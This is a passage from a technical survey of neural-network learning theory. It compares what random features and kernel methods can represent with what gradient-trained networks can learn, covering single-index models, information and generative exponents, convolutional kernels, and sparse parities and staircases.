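A layer of a few thousand units could explain much of a two-bit parity but almost nothing of a four-bit parity. On the sphere, the counts are slightly higher (5,049 at degree 2 and 171,600 at degree 3) because squares and other repeated factors add functions.

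The table also shows that the asymptotic theorem can be far off at realistic sizes. For d = 100, the theorem predicts that random features miss degree 2 entirely at widths between d = 100 and d² = 10,000, but the ceiling at width 4,096 is 83%. The number of products is closer to d^k/k! than to d^k, and the factor k!, which is 24 at degree 4, disappears from the exponents as d goes to infinity. The exact number of products is therefore a better guide for a particular experiment than the power of d.

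### Inputs with a few dominant directions

All of these results assume that no direction in the input stands out. Natural data rarely satisfies this assumption. In images, slow changes in brightness across the picture account for much more of the variance than fine detail. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied a simple model of such data. The target depends only on d₀ of the d input directions, and the variance along each of these is r² times the variance along each of the others. Kernel methods and random features then behave as if the number of inputs were

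d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Capturing degree ℓ takes on the order of d_eff^ℓ features or examples instead of d^ℓ.

A smaller effective dimension can greatly reduce the number of features needed. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, d was 1,024, d₀ was 16 and the target had degree 4. With equal variances, d_eff is 1,024, and its fourth power is about a trillion. At r² = 8, d_eff falls to 128 and its fourth power to 268 million. At r² = 64, they fall to 16 and 65,536, and the kernel method does as well as if it had been given the 16 relevant directions. When they rescaled the number of features by the effective dimension, the error curves for different values of r² nearly coincided. Networks with trained hidden weights had much lower errors that depended less on r², since training can find the relevant directions even when they do not stand out in variance.

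The same group then changed the covariance of real images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a trained network, its tangent model, random features and the corresponding kernel methods all had similar accuracy at first. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail in both training and test images, which made the variances more equal. The accuracy of the fixed-feature methods dropped quickly, while the trained network lost less. Replacing the coarse structure with matched random noise had a similar effect, both on Fashion-MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These experiments support the explanation by effective dimension, but noise also removes information, which may hurt some methods more than others for reasons unrelated to effective dimension.

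More recent work treats variances that decline gradually. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, consider Gaussian inputs whose j-th direction has variance proportional to j^(−α), with the total set to 1. For polynomial kernels with α at most 1, the eigenvalue of a product of k different coordinates is approximately

hₖ k! × (the product of the k variances),

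where hₖ is the kernel's coefficient at degree k. With equal variances, each factor is 1/d, and the result is the familiar order d^(−k).

When α = 0.5 and d = 100, the strongest direction has 5.4% of the total variance and the weakest has 0.54%. The eigenvalue of the product of the three strongest directions is about 64 times larger than it would be with equal variances, and that of the three weakest is about 6 times smaller. Two labels of the same degree in the same data can therefore differ 400-fold in how strongly the kernel represents them.

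Rizzi and colleagues find that about d^(m(1−α)) examples are enough when α is below 1 and the target, of degree m, is well aligned with the strongest directions. For m = 4 and α = 0.5, the requirement drops from d⁴ to d². *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) had shown that uneven variances reduce the number of examples needed. If α exceeds 1, the effective dimension stays finite no matter how many input coordinates there are.

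The limits proved so far are looser for inputs with unequal variances than for inputs with equal variances. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) shows that, for about d^q Gaussian examples with unequal variances, the matrix of kernel values behaves like that of a polynomial kernel of degree at most 4q/3, rounded down. The conjectured limit is q, so with d³ examples it remains open whether degree 4 can matter.

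There is evidence that degree also helps determine how many features are needed for real images, after accounting for the unequal variances in the data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as Hermite polynomials in a formula that requires only the kernel and the data covariance. The formula closely predicted both the eigenvalues and the eigenfunctions in four combinations of kernels and image datasets. To judge whether a label is hard for random features, a researcher should therefore consider both its degree and the variance of the directions it depends on.

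### Stacking random layers

Adding more fully connected random layers helps very little, even though a second layer can multiply the products formed by the first. The limiting kernel of a deep random network still depends only on the angle between the inputs, so it gives all products of the same degree the same eigenvalue. Depth can change the shares pₖ, but not the number of products of each degree.

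A second random ReLU layer replaces κ(u) with κ(κ(u)), which is approximately 0.494 + 0.302u + 0.138u² + 0.029u³ + 0.016u⁴. The share at degree 4 rises from 1.3% to 1.6%, a tiny gain when there are almost 4 million products to cover. The share at degree 3 rises from zero to about 3%, so two layers can represent three-bit parities, which a single ReLU layer without biases cannot. Adding biases to the single layer would also fix this.

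Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved a related result for a fixed number of inputs and increasing degree k. The eigenvalues of the random-feature kernel shrink in proportion to k^(−d−2), and those of the tangent kernel in proportion to k^(−d), whatever the number of layers. The reason lies in how the kernel behaves for two almost identical inputs. Near u = 1,

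κ(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + c t^(3/2), with c = 2√2/(3π).

The power 3/2 determines how fast the eigenvalues shrink. Applying κ a second time gives 1 − t + 2c t^(3/2), so the constant doubles and the power stays the same. Stacking units that output only 0 or 1 does change the power and makes the eigenvalues shrink more slowly, but the gradients of these units are zero, so ordinary training cannot adjust the hidden layers.

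The experiments agree with the theory but do not test hard labels. On MNIST, kernel versions of random networks with two to five layers all had accuracies between 98.60% and 98.67%. In a simulation with four inputs and a smooth target, a finite random network with one hidden layer did better than a wider-ranging design with two hidden layers, despite having fewer weights. Bietti and Bach note that their result does not rule out a benefit of depth in other architectures, such as convolutional networks.

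### Convolution and local products

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of the input, so each unit depends only on neighboring variables. Unlike random depth, this structure changes which products receive a share of the kernel. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, analyzed this effect for d fair bits arranged in a circle and patches of q neighboring bits.

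With one convolutional layer, the kernel contains only products whose variables all fit into a single patch, and every other product has an eigenvalue of zero. If d = 100 and q = 10, only 8,400 of the 3,921,225 products of four bits are local. Each local product can have a much larger share of the kernel because the others have none. The layer can represent the product of ten neighboring bits, but it cannot represent the product of bits 1 and 50 at any width, even though that product has only degree 2.

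The spacing of the variables matters even within a patch, because a product's eigenvalue is proportional to the number of patches that contain all its variables. Four adjacent bits lie together in seven patches of width 10, whereas bits 1, 4, 7 and 10 share only one. The product of the adjacent bits therefore has an eigenvalue seven times as large, although both products have degree 4.

For local targets of degree ℓ that stay the same when the whole input shifts around the circle, the number of examples needed grows as follows:

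- d^ℓ for a fully connected kernel, or 100 million when d = 100 and ℓ = 4;
- dq^(ℓ−1) for a convolutional kernel with patches of width 10, or 100,000;
- q^(ℓ−1) if the network also averages over all positions, an operation called global pooling, or 1,000.

These are orders of magnitude, without constant factors. Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the predictions with d = 30, q = 10 and a target that sums the products of all runs of three adjacent bits. The fully connected kernel needed the most examples, with a predicted threshold of 27,000, and the convolutional kernel with global pooling needed the fewest, with a predicted threshold of 100. They then made the signs of the products alternate around the circle, so the target was no longer invariant to shifts. The convolutional kernel without pooling did as well as before, but both kernels with global pooling failed completely because averaging over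 positions cancels the alternating pattern.

This analysis covers a single convolutional layer and independent, evenly distributed bits. It leaves out the strongly unequal variances of natural images. Further layers can combine distant patches and so represent products that one layer misses. Depth is therefore more useful in convolutional networks than in fully connected random networks. Misiakiewicz and Mei cite CIFAR-10 accuracies of 80.9% for a convolutional kernel with one layer and 88.2% for one with three.

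A fully connected random layer with evenly spread inputs can thus need impractically many features to represent a product of four variables. A convolutional random layer can need far fewer if the variables are neighbors, as can either kind of layer if the variables have unusually large variance. Whether a high-degree label is hard to represent therefore depends on the input distribution and the architecture.

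## Targets that depend on one hidden direction

Many functions of 100 inputs vary along only one direction in input space. Suppose the inputs x are d independent standard Gaussian numbers and the label is

y = g(u·x),

where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and g is a function of one variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The label has a high degree whenever g does, so a fully connected random layer pays the full price of that degree, even though the label ignores every direction except u. A network that trains its hidden weights can turn them toward u, and then it only has to fit a curve.

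### Covering every direction in advance

Let hₖ be the k-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to have variance 1. For two unit vectors u and v,

E[hₖ(u·x)hₖ(v·x)] = (u·v)ᵏ.

In 100 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions u and v is typically about 0.1 in size, so the cubic targets h₃(u·x) and h₃(v·x) have a correlation of about 0.001. Different directions therefore give almost uncorrelated labels, and features drawn without knowledge of u have to be able to fit the labels for every direction.

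By the dimension argument, 10,000 fixed features can explain at most 8.5% of the variance of h₃(u·x) when d = 100, averaged over all directions u. Explaining half of the variance takes at least 83,300 features. One small part of the target needs far fewer, because the 100 functions xⱼ(|x|² − 102), one for each input coordinate, together explain 2.9% of the variance whatever u is.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019) point out in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that the difficulty arises even when g is linear. If the features are at most d/2 random linear functions w·x, the best readout for u·x almost always has a mean squared error of at least 1/4, because u rarely lies close to the span of the random directions.

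If training aligns every hidden weight vector with u, and the biases differ, the hidden layer is a set of random features of the single number u·x. The number of units needed to fit a smooth g then no longer depends on d.

### A single ReLU unit with very large weights

Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem concerns one of the simplest single-index targets, a ReLU unit max(w·x + b, 0). The features can be any functions f(Wx) in which the rows of W are random unit vectors, so they include the units of a random network of any depth, as long as their outputs are not exponentially large. For large enough d, there is a bias b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 such that the following holds for every weight vector w of length d³. With probability close to 1, any readout of N features that approximates the unit with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less must satisfy

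N · max|aᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where the aᵢ are the readout weights and c is a positive constant that the theorem does not specify. Either the width or the largest readout weight must therefore be exponential in d. The later theorem by Kamath and colleagues removed the second option. Yehudai and Shamir also cover features of any form, including tangent features, but in that case they show only that some w is hard.

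The proof uses a zigzag wave like the one that represents a parity. The wave has height 1 and period 4, and its input is w·x, where w is a random vector with norm d. Since w·x has a standard deviation of d, it typically passes through many periods. The wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, so features with moderate readout weights cannot approximate it. But the wave is also the sum of a constant and 6d² + 1 ReLU units. If the features could approximate every unit with an error of order 1/d², they could approximate the wave, so there must be at least one unit they cannot approximate this well. Multiplying that unit by d² raises the error from order 1/d² to a constant, but also increases the norm of the weights to d³ and the bias to order d⁴.

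At d = 100, the hard unit can have a weight vector of length one million and a bias of up to 600 million. A ReLU unit of ordinary size is much easier. If w has length 1 and there is no bias, then with z = w·x,

max(z, 0) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z²

has a mean squared error of 0.011, which already meets the theorem's tolerance of 0.02. Random features can represent this quadratic with a width of order d². The two results are compatible because stretching w to length d³ multiplies the squared error by d⁶, or a trillion at d = 100, while the tolerance stays the same. For weights of length 1, Yehudai and Shamir's argument rules out only typical errors below 1/(50d³), about 0.00000002.

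The exponential bound therefore concerns approximation to extreme precision relative to the size of the target, and does not imply that a ReLU unit of modest size is a difficult label to fit.

### The information exponent

Whether gradient descent can find u depends on the lowest degree above zero at which g has a nonzero Hermite coefficient, not the highest. This lowest degree is the information exponent k. It is 1 for z and the ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. It is 1 for z³, because the Hermite expansion of z³ includes a linear term.

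Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced this exponent and showed how it sets the number of examples. They studied online gradient descent, which takes one step on each example and never uses that example again. A short calculation gives their rates. Let the learner be a single unit g(w·x) with w of length 1, and let m = w·u be its overlap with the hidden direction. If cⱼ is the coefficient of g on hⱼ, the average product of the learner's output and the label is

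Σⱼ cⱼ² mʲ.

Raising this average is the learner's only way to fit the label better, and its slope in m is Σⱼ j cⱼ² mʲ⁻¹. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d with u. Powers of such a small number fall off quickly, so the lowest degree dominates and the slope is of order

d^(−(k−1)/2).

At d = 100, ignoring constants, the initial signal is 1 for k = 1, 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.01 for k = 3.

This signal competes with noise. The gradient from one example is a random vector with a squared length of about d. A step of size η raises m by η times the signal on average, but the noise also lengthens w, and rescaling w to length 1 lowers m by about η²dm/2. With the best η, the average gain per example is of order

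(signal)²/(dm) = m^(2k−3)/d.

In total, going from m = 1/√d to a constant overlap takes on the order of d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online gradient descent fails with fewer examples than this and succeeds with slightly more. For k ≥ 3, their guarantee of success requires (log d)² times as many examples.

For k = 3, the gain per example is 125 times larger at an overlap of 0.5 than at 0.1. Learning is therefore a long search near zero overlap followed by a short descent. When k is at least 2, the fraction of the data used in the descent goes to zero as d grows.

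The high-degree parts of a label determine how many examples a kernel method needs, so it can need far more than online gradient descent does for the same label. With g(z) = z³, a kernel method needs on the order of d³ examples to capture the cubic part, which holds 40% of the variance, while online gradient descent can find u from the linear part with on the order of d examples. Subtracting 3z removes the linear part, so with g(z) = z³ − 3z, gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples, while the kernel method still needs on the order of d³.

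### Smoothing the loss

Gradient descent on the squared loss uses the labels only through averages of y·q(x), called correlational queries, where the function q does not involve y. Two targets with different directions have a correlation of about d^(−k/2), so these queries give little information about u. A lower bound for correlational queries suggests that an efficient learner needs at least d^(k/2) examples, which is fewer than the d^(k−1) that online gradient descent needs when k is above 2. The step from queries to examples is heuristic because it treats random sampling error as if an adversary had chosen it.

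Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, closed this gap by changing the loss. At each w, they replaced the loss by its average over points obtained by moving w a distance λ in a random perpendicular direction and rescaling to length 1. For k = 3, the average of m³ becomes approximately

(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³.

The new term is linear in m, so its slope does not vanish at zero overlap. The factor 1/λ³ shrinks the signal and the noise equally. The best choice is λ = d^(1/4), which makes λ²/d equal to 1/√d. At d = 100 this is 0.1, compared with m² = 0.01 in the slope of the original loss. The signal is about ten times stronger relative to the noise, so the gain per example is about a hundred times larger at the start. The total number of examples needed falls from d² to d^1.5, and in general from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2), apart from logarithms.

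In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and between 256 and 8,192 inputs, the number of examples grew as a power of d close to the predicted one. For the third Hermite polynomial, very strong smoothing amounts to averaging y(|x|² − d − 2)x over the examples, so it uses the same functions that efficiently explain 2.9% of the target's variance.

### Reusing data

Ordinary training visits each example many times, and this gives it access to more than correlational queries. Consider a single unit s(w·x) that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps of size η on the same example, with only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step sets w to ηys′(0)x. The second step then adds η times

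y s′(ηs′(0)|x|²y) x.

Since |x|² is close to d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of s′ a moderate multiple of y. The second step therefore acts as if the label were a nonlinear function of y rather than y itself.

Replacing y with a function of y, such as y³, can create a linear signal where none existed. For y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, but the average of y³z is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. A network that in effect trains on y³ can therefore find u as easily as if the target had a linear part.

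Dandi, Troiani and colleagues proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that two steps on the same batch, with a number of examples proportional to d, are enough for a positive overlap with u in cases like this. In their simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU unit learned the direction of a third Hermite polynomial in two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Neither method worked for the fourth Hermite polynomial. It is an even function, so replacing u by −u leaves every label unchanged, and no function of y can have a linear correlation with u·x. Breaking this symmetry takes a number of steps that grows with d.

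Overlap with u does not guarantee accurate predictions. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can reach a small test error on any single-index polynomial with on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm draws a new batch after every two steps, trains the hidden weights before the readout, and uses specially designed nonlinearities. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, a ReLU network with 1,024 units learned the third Hermite polynomial from a number of examples roughly proportional to d when it trained repeatedly on the same batch. Online training failed to find the direction even with on the order of d² examples.

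### The generative exponent

If training can transform the labels, the information exponent of the original label no longer determines how hard the target is to learn. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. For example, the third and the hundred-and-third Hermite polynomials both have a generative exponent of 1, although their information exponents are 3 and 103.

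For some functions, no transformation of the label y = g(z) is correlated with a Hermite polynomial in z of degree 1, 2 or 3. One example is g(z) = z²exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4. Knowing y leaves two possible values of z², one below 1 and one above. Their probability-weighted average is exactly 1 for every y, the same as the average of z² without the label. No function of y is therefore correlated with z² − 1, and since g is even, none is correlated with z or z³ − 3z either.

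Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent k is at least 2, learners restricted to statistical queries, which are noisy averages of any function of x and y, need on the order of d^(k/2) examples. They gave an efficient algorithm that matches this bound, but a brute-force search over directions needs only on the order of d examples. With d = 100 and k = 4, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100. Methods from lattice theory can beat the bound on some periodic targets with noiseless labels.

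When k is above 2, the network algorithm of Lee and colleagues needs d^(k−1) examples, which is a million in the same case. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) examines whether two-layer networks can close this remaining gap.

### The third Hermite polynomial with 100 inputs

For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the four approaches compare as follows.

| Method | Order of sample size | At d = 100 | Factors left out |
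|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d³ | 1,000,000 | A constant; the number of cubic functions is about d³/6, or 171,700 |
| Online gradient descent | d² | 10,000 | A constant and, in the guarantee, (log d)², which is about 21 |
| Online gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 1,000 | A constant and a power of log d |
| Gradient descent that reuses data | d | 100 | A power of log d and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of g |

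These figures are not practical sample sizes. With the factor of 21, the guarantee for online gradient descent rises to about 210,000 examples, more than the number of cubic functions, so at d = 100 the proofs do not establish that online training beats a kernel method. With more inputs, the exponents decide the comparison. At d = 10,000, the four orders are a trillion, 100 million, one million and 10,000. The kernel row gives a limit that no kernel depending only on inner products can substantially improve on, while the other rows describe what particular algorithms achieve.

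### One large gradient step

A network can find the hidden direction in a single step if g has a component of degree 1 or 2. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed the first step on the hidden weights of a two-layer network, followed by a ridge-regression readout fitted to new data. They let the numbers of inputs, units and examples grow in proportion. The first gradient moves every hidden unit along almost the same vector,

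(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

by an amount proportional to the unit's own readout weight. This vector estimates the average of yx, which equals u times the linear coefficient of g. The step therefore adds a shared component along u to weights that were random before.

The size of the step determines whether it helps with the nonlinear part of the label. A small step improves on the random features, but the readout still cannot beat the best linear function of the raw input. A step larger by a factor of order √N changes the weights by an amount comparable to their initial size. For some targets, the readout then has a lower error than is possible at that sample size with random features, the tangent kernel, or any kernel that depends only on inner products or distances.

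When g has no linear part, the next term in the gradient can supply the hidden direction instead. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, then shows that the initial gradient for a ReLU unit with weights wⱼ is approximately proportional to Hwⱼ, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. For a single-index target, H is a multiple of uuᵀ, so Hwⱼ points along u or −u for every wⱼ. The paper's algorithm uses enough weight decay to erase the initial weights, so after one step every hidden unit points almost exactly along u or −u. It then redraws the biases and fits the readout. Separating this part of the gradient from the noise takes on the order of d² examples, whatever the degree of g.

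One test of the method used 10 inputs and a target with half its variance at degree 2 and half at degree 4. The one-step network's excess error fell directly from that of a constant prediction to nearly zero, even with only 100 units. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the degree-2 half.

The method fails when the target is only the third Hermite polynomial, because that polynomial's second derivative averages to zero. In another experiment, the network first trained on a target with both a quadratic and a cubic part. A new readout of the same hidden layer then learned the pure cubic from a number of examples that did not grow with d. The theory extends this to any polynomial of u·x, so a linear probe on such a layer could decode labels that the network was not trained on.

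### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on r hidden directions, y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x). The one-step method of Damian and colleagues also works here if H has rank r, because the gradients then span all r directions. To learn a polynomial of degree p, the method needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples, while a kernel method needs on the order of dᵖ. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, these expressions equal 21,600 and 100 million. The readout must still fit a degree-p polynomial, but in 2 dimensions instead of 100.

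If early gradients reach only some of the directions, online training may find the others later, in stages, as also happens when networks learn parities. Reusing data can shorten this process. For y = x₁ + (x₂³ − 3x₂), online gradient descent finds the x₁ direction quickly and the x₂ direction slowly, because y has no linear correlation with x₂. The average of y³x₂ is again 324, so the theorem of Dandi and colleagues implies that a suitable network can find both directions in two steps on the same batch.

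Kernel methods can also find hidden directions if they use their own predictions. The average gradient outer product is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs, where f is the fitted predictor. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which f varies most. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that this matrix recovers the relevant subspace of multi-index targets. The lower bounds for fixed features do not apply to a kernel method that uses this matrix to reweight its inputs.

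For a quadratic single-index target, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) shows that reusing the whole dataset at every step requires fewer examples than online training, which needs d log d. It also describes concurrent work by Montanari and Wang, who derived sharp thresholds at which full-batch gradient descent recovers the first part of the hidden subspace in multi-index models.

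*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can open a large gap between the number of examples that contain enough information to learn the target and the number that efficient algorithms need, even when the generative exponent suggests no such gap. In committee machines, whose output is a sum of functions of several hidden directions, the same mechanism makes the individual directions hard to separate even without strong noise. A network may therefore capture their combined effect long before any of its units matches one of them.

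## How trained networks learn sparse parities

Five ReLU units can compute the product of five bits out of 50, but only if their weights select the right five. Finding those bits is hard because a partly correct guess provides no signal. The product of four relevant bits has zero correlation with the label, just like the product of four irrelevant ones.

Gradient descent nevertheless finds the relevant bits in small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of d = 10, 20 or 30, with uniformly random inputs and fresh examples at every step. The networks included two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, networks with polynomial units, and single units with a zigzag or sinusoidal nonlinearity. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the initial weights and the loss function.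 In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs learned the parity within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. Small transformers, and two-layer networks with only k hidden units, needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k, although the exponent increased for larger d.

### The gap between relevant and irrelevant weights

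A single ReLU unit shows where the signal comes from. Suppose all its weights start at 1 and the loss is −yf(x), which falls as the output f(x) becomes more correlated with the label y. For the parity χ_S, the gradient on weight i is minus the average of

χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, the two copies of xᵢ cancel, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product gains a bit and becomes a parity of k + 1 bits. Each gradient is therefore the correlation of the last factor with a parity of either k − 1 or k + 1 bits. When d is odd, the last factor equals one half plus half the majority vote of all the bits, and the majority vote is less correlated with larger parities.

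With 51 inputs and k = 4, the gradient has magnitude of about 0.00115 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. Both are tiny, but they differ by a factor of 16. For odd k, this unit receives no signal, because the expansion of the majority vote contains only products of an odd number of bits. A suitable bias would add the missing products of an even number of bits.

An average over B examples has a sampling error of about 0.7/√B, which falls to the size of the relevant gradient only at about 380,000 examples. In general, the gap is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so on the order of d^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant bits, up to a logarithmic factor.

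Barak and colleagues turned this calculation into a guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks and even k. It requires on the order of 2ᵏ k log k units, initial weights of ±1, and batches of on the order of dᵏ log d examples. With batches this large, the relevant bits can be distinguished from the others after a single step. The guarantee does not cover the experiments with Gaussian initial weights or batches of one example. Extending it would require lower bounds on the correlations between parities and more general threshold functions, and few such bounds are known.

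A wider network can learn a parity from a less precise gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that one unit connected to all inputs can identify any k-bit parity from a single gradient, provided that the error in the gradient is less than half the gap. A network with a separate group of k units for every set of k − 1 bits can tolerate an error of order 1/k, but it needs 1,151,500 units for a parity of five bits out of 50.

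### Progress while the accuracy stays flat

With small batches, noise hides the gap at any one step, but the relevant weights keep receiving a push in a consistent direction. Barak and colleagues analyzed this process exactly for a network that multiplies k linear functions together. Each function receives its own block of d/k inputs, and each block contains one relevant bit. With the loss −yf(x), the average gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. On a relevant weight, its size is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones share a value w that grows as

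dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first and then sharply as t approaches 1. Suppose there are 300 inputs in three blocks of 100. At t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy is only 50.2% because the 99 irrelevant bits in each block still dominate. At t = 0.9 the relevant weights have reached 10 and accuracy is 66%. For k ≥ 3, the share of training time before accuracy reaches 51% approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

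Ordinary networks behaved similarly. During the long plateau in accuracy, the largest change in any weight since initialization grew steadily, which distinguished these runs from training on random labels. The timing is also evidence against the networks finding the right bits by luck. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples the network received. Adding width stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas more parallel guesses would have kept speeding up a random search.

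When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small fixed dataset with weight decay, some fitted the training examples long before they could predict new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. A probe for the parity could therefore fail on held-out inputs for most of training, even while the relevant weights are growing.

### Inputs that expose the relevant bits

The push toward the relevant bits is much stronger if the bits are not always independent. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) constructs such a case for odd k. In half of the examples, all bits are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits are random.

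When an odd number of bits are all equal, their product equals each of them. Each relevant bit therefore matches the label on the second half of the data. On the uniform half, its correlation with the label is zero for k ≥ 3, so its overall correlation is ½. The irrelevant bits are uncorrelated with the label.

Because of this difference, the first gradient step adds nearly the same amount to every relevant weight of a suitable hidden unit and almost nothing to the irrelevant ones, while a strong weight penalty removes the initial weights. The unit then responds to the sum of the relevant bits. A randomly initialized unit is suitable with probability at least 1/(14√k), so a wide layer contains many such units with different slopes. A readout can combine their outputs into the zigzag function that computes the parity, and later training mainly fits this readout.

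Fixed features still fail because they have to represent the parity on the uniform half. The correlations reveal the relevant bits to any method, but a fixed-feature method cannot use them to build new units. Daniely and Malach considered any N features with values between −1 and 1 and readout vectors of length at most B. If k ≤ d/16, some set of k bits leaves a hinge loss of at least

½ − √N B/(√2 · 2ᵏ).

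With k = 21, a million features and B = 100, the loss is at least 0.466, compared with 1 for a readout that always outputs zero. The bound stays below ½ because a linear readout can fit the half of the data in which the relevant bits agree.

The guarantee for the trained network requires k to be at most of order d^(1/10). With its unspecified constants set to 1, the error bound for k = 3 is informative only with more than 80 million hidden units and about 10¹⁶ inputs. The theorem therefore proves a separation for very large d but does not explain why training succeeds at practical sizes.

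An experiment with handwritten digits supports the same conclusion at a realistic scale. Models had to decide whether the digits in an image strip had an even or odd sum. With one digit, a trained ReLU network with 512 hidden units was only slightly better than fixed-feature methods. With three digits, it reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a network confined to its tangent model barely beat chance. The random-feature models had only 512 features, so they may have failed just because they had too few. The tangent model is a fairer comparison because it had the same architecture as the trained network.

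### Learning XOR from about d examples

With uniform inputs, a kernel method needs on the order of d² examples to learn XOR, the parity of two bits. *Regularization Matters* (2018) showed that an infinitely wide ReLU network can learn XOR from far fewer. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists this network as needing on the order of d/ε examples to reach a test error of ε, with no finite bound on training time.

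Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, achieved nearly the same sample size with an efficient method. A ReLU network of width polylog(d) learns XOR from d · polylog(d) examples when standard minibatch SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss.

Glasgow's proof divides training into two phases. At first the network's output is small, so the hidden units hardly affect one another, and a few of them learn the two relevant bits. The readout weights of these units then grow along with their input weights, so these units come to dominate the output, and further training balances them. Most hidden units don't need to learn anything about the label. As Kou and colleagues note, the guarantee requires d to grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε, so it is of little use for very small errors at moderate d.

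### Staircases and leaps

Larger parities become much easier if the label also contains simpler terms. Compare two labels on d random bits:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three bits and have degree 3, so a kernel method needs on the order of d³ examples to capture either one fully. The first is a staircase, in which each term multiplies the previous term by one new bit. Gradient descent can learn x₁ immediately because the label is correlated with it. Once a hidden unit is active mainly when x₁ = 1, it trains mainly on examples whose label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which is correlated with x₂. After learning x₂, the network can learn x₃ in the same way. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone is not correlated with any single bit, so the network has to learn all three together from a very weak signal.

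Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a number called the leap. For each ordering of the target's terms, they count the new bits that each term introduces and take the largest count. The leap L is the smallest value of this maximum over all orderings. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the pure product a leap of 3. A four-bit parity has a leap of 4, but adding x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ lowers it to 2. For Gaussian inputs, repeated factors count separately, and the leap of a single Hermite polynomial in one coordinate equals its information exponent.

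Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online gradient descent on a fully connected network needs on the order of d^max(L−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100, this gives 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the product, ignoring constant factors. The conjecture covers both Gaussian and random-bit inputs, and it allows exceptions for some choices of coefficients. For example, the coefficients of some leap-1 functions of bits cancel so that two-layer networks cannot learn these functions in order d steps.

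The proof covers a narrower case, in which a two-layer network with smooth units learns a class of targets on Gaussian inputs, and the two layers are trained separately with modified gradient steps. For random bits, earlier work had shown that two-layer networks learn typical leap-1 targets in order d steps and that a pure four-bit product takes longer, but how much longer remained an open question.

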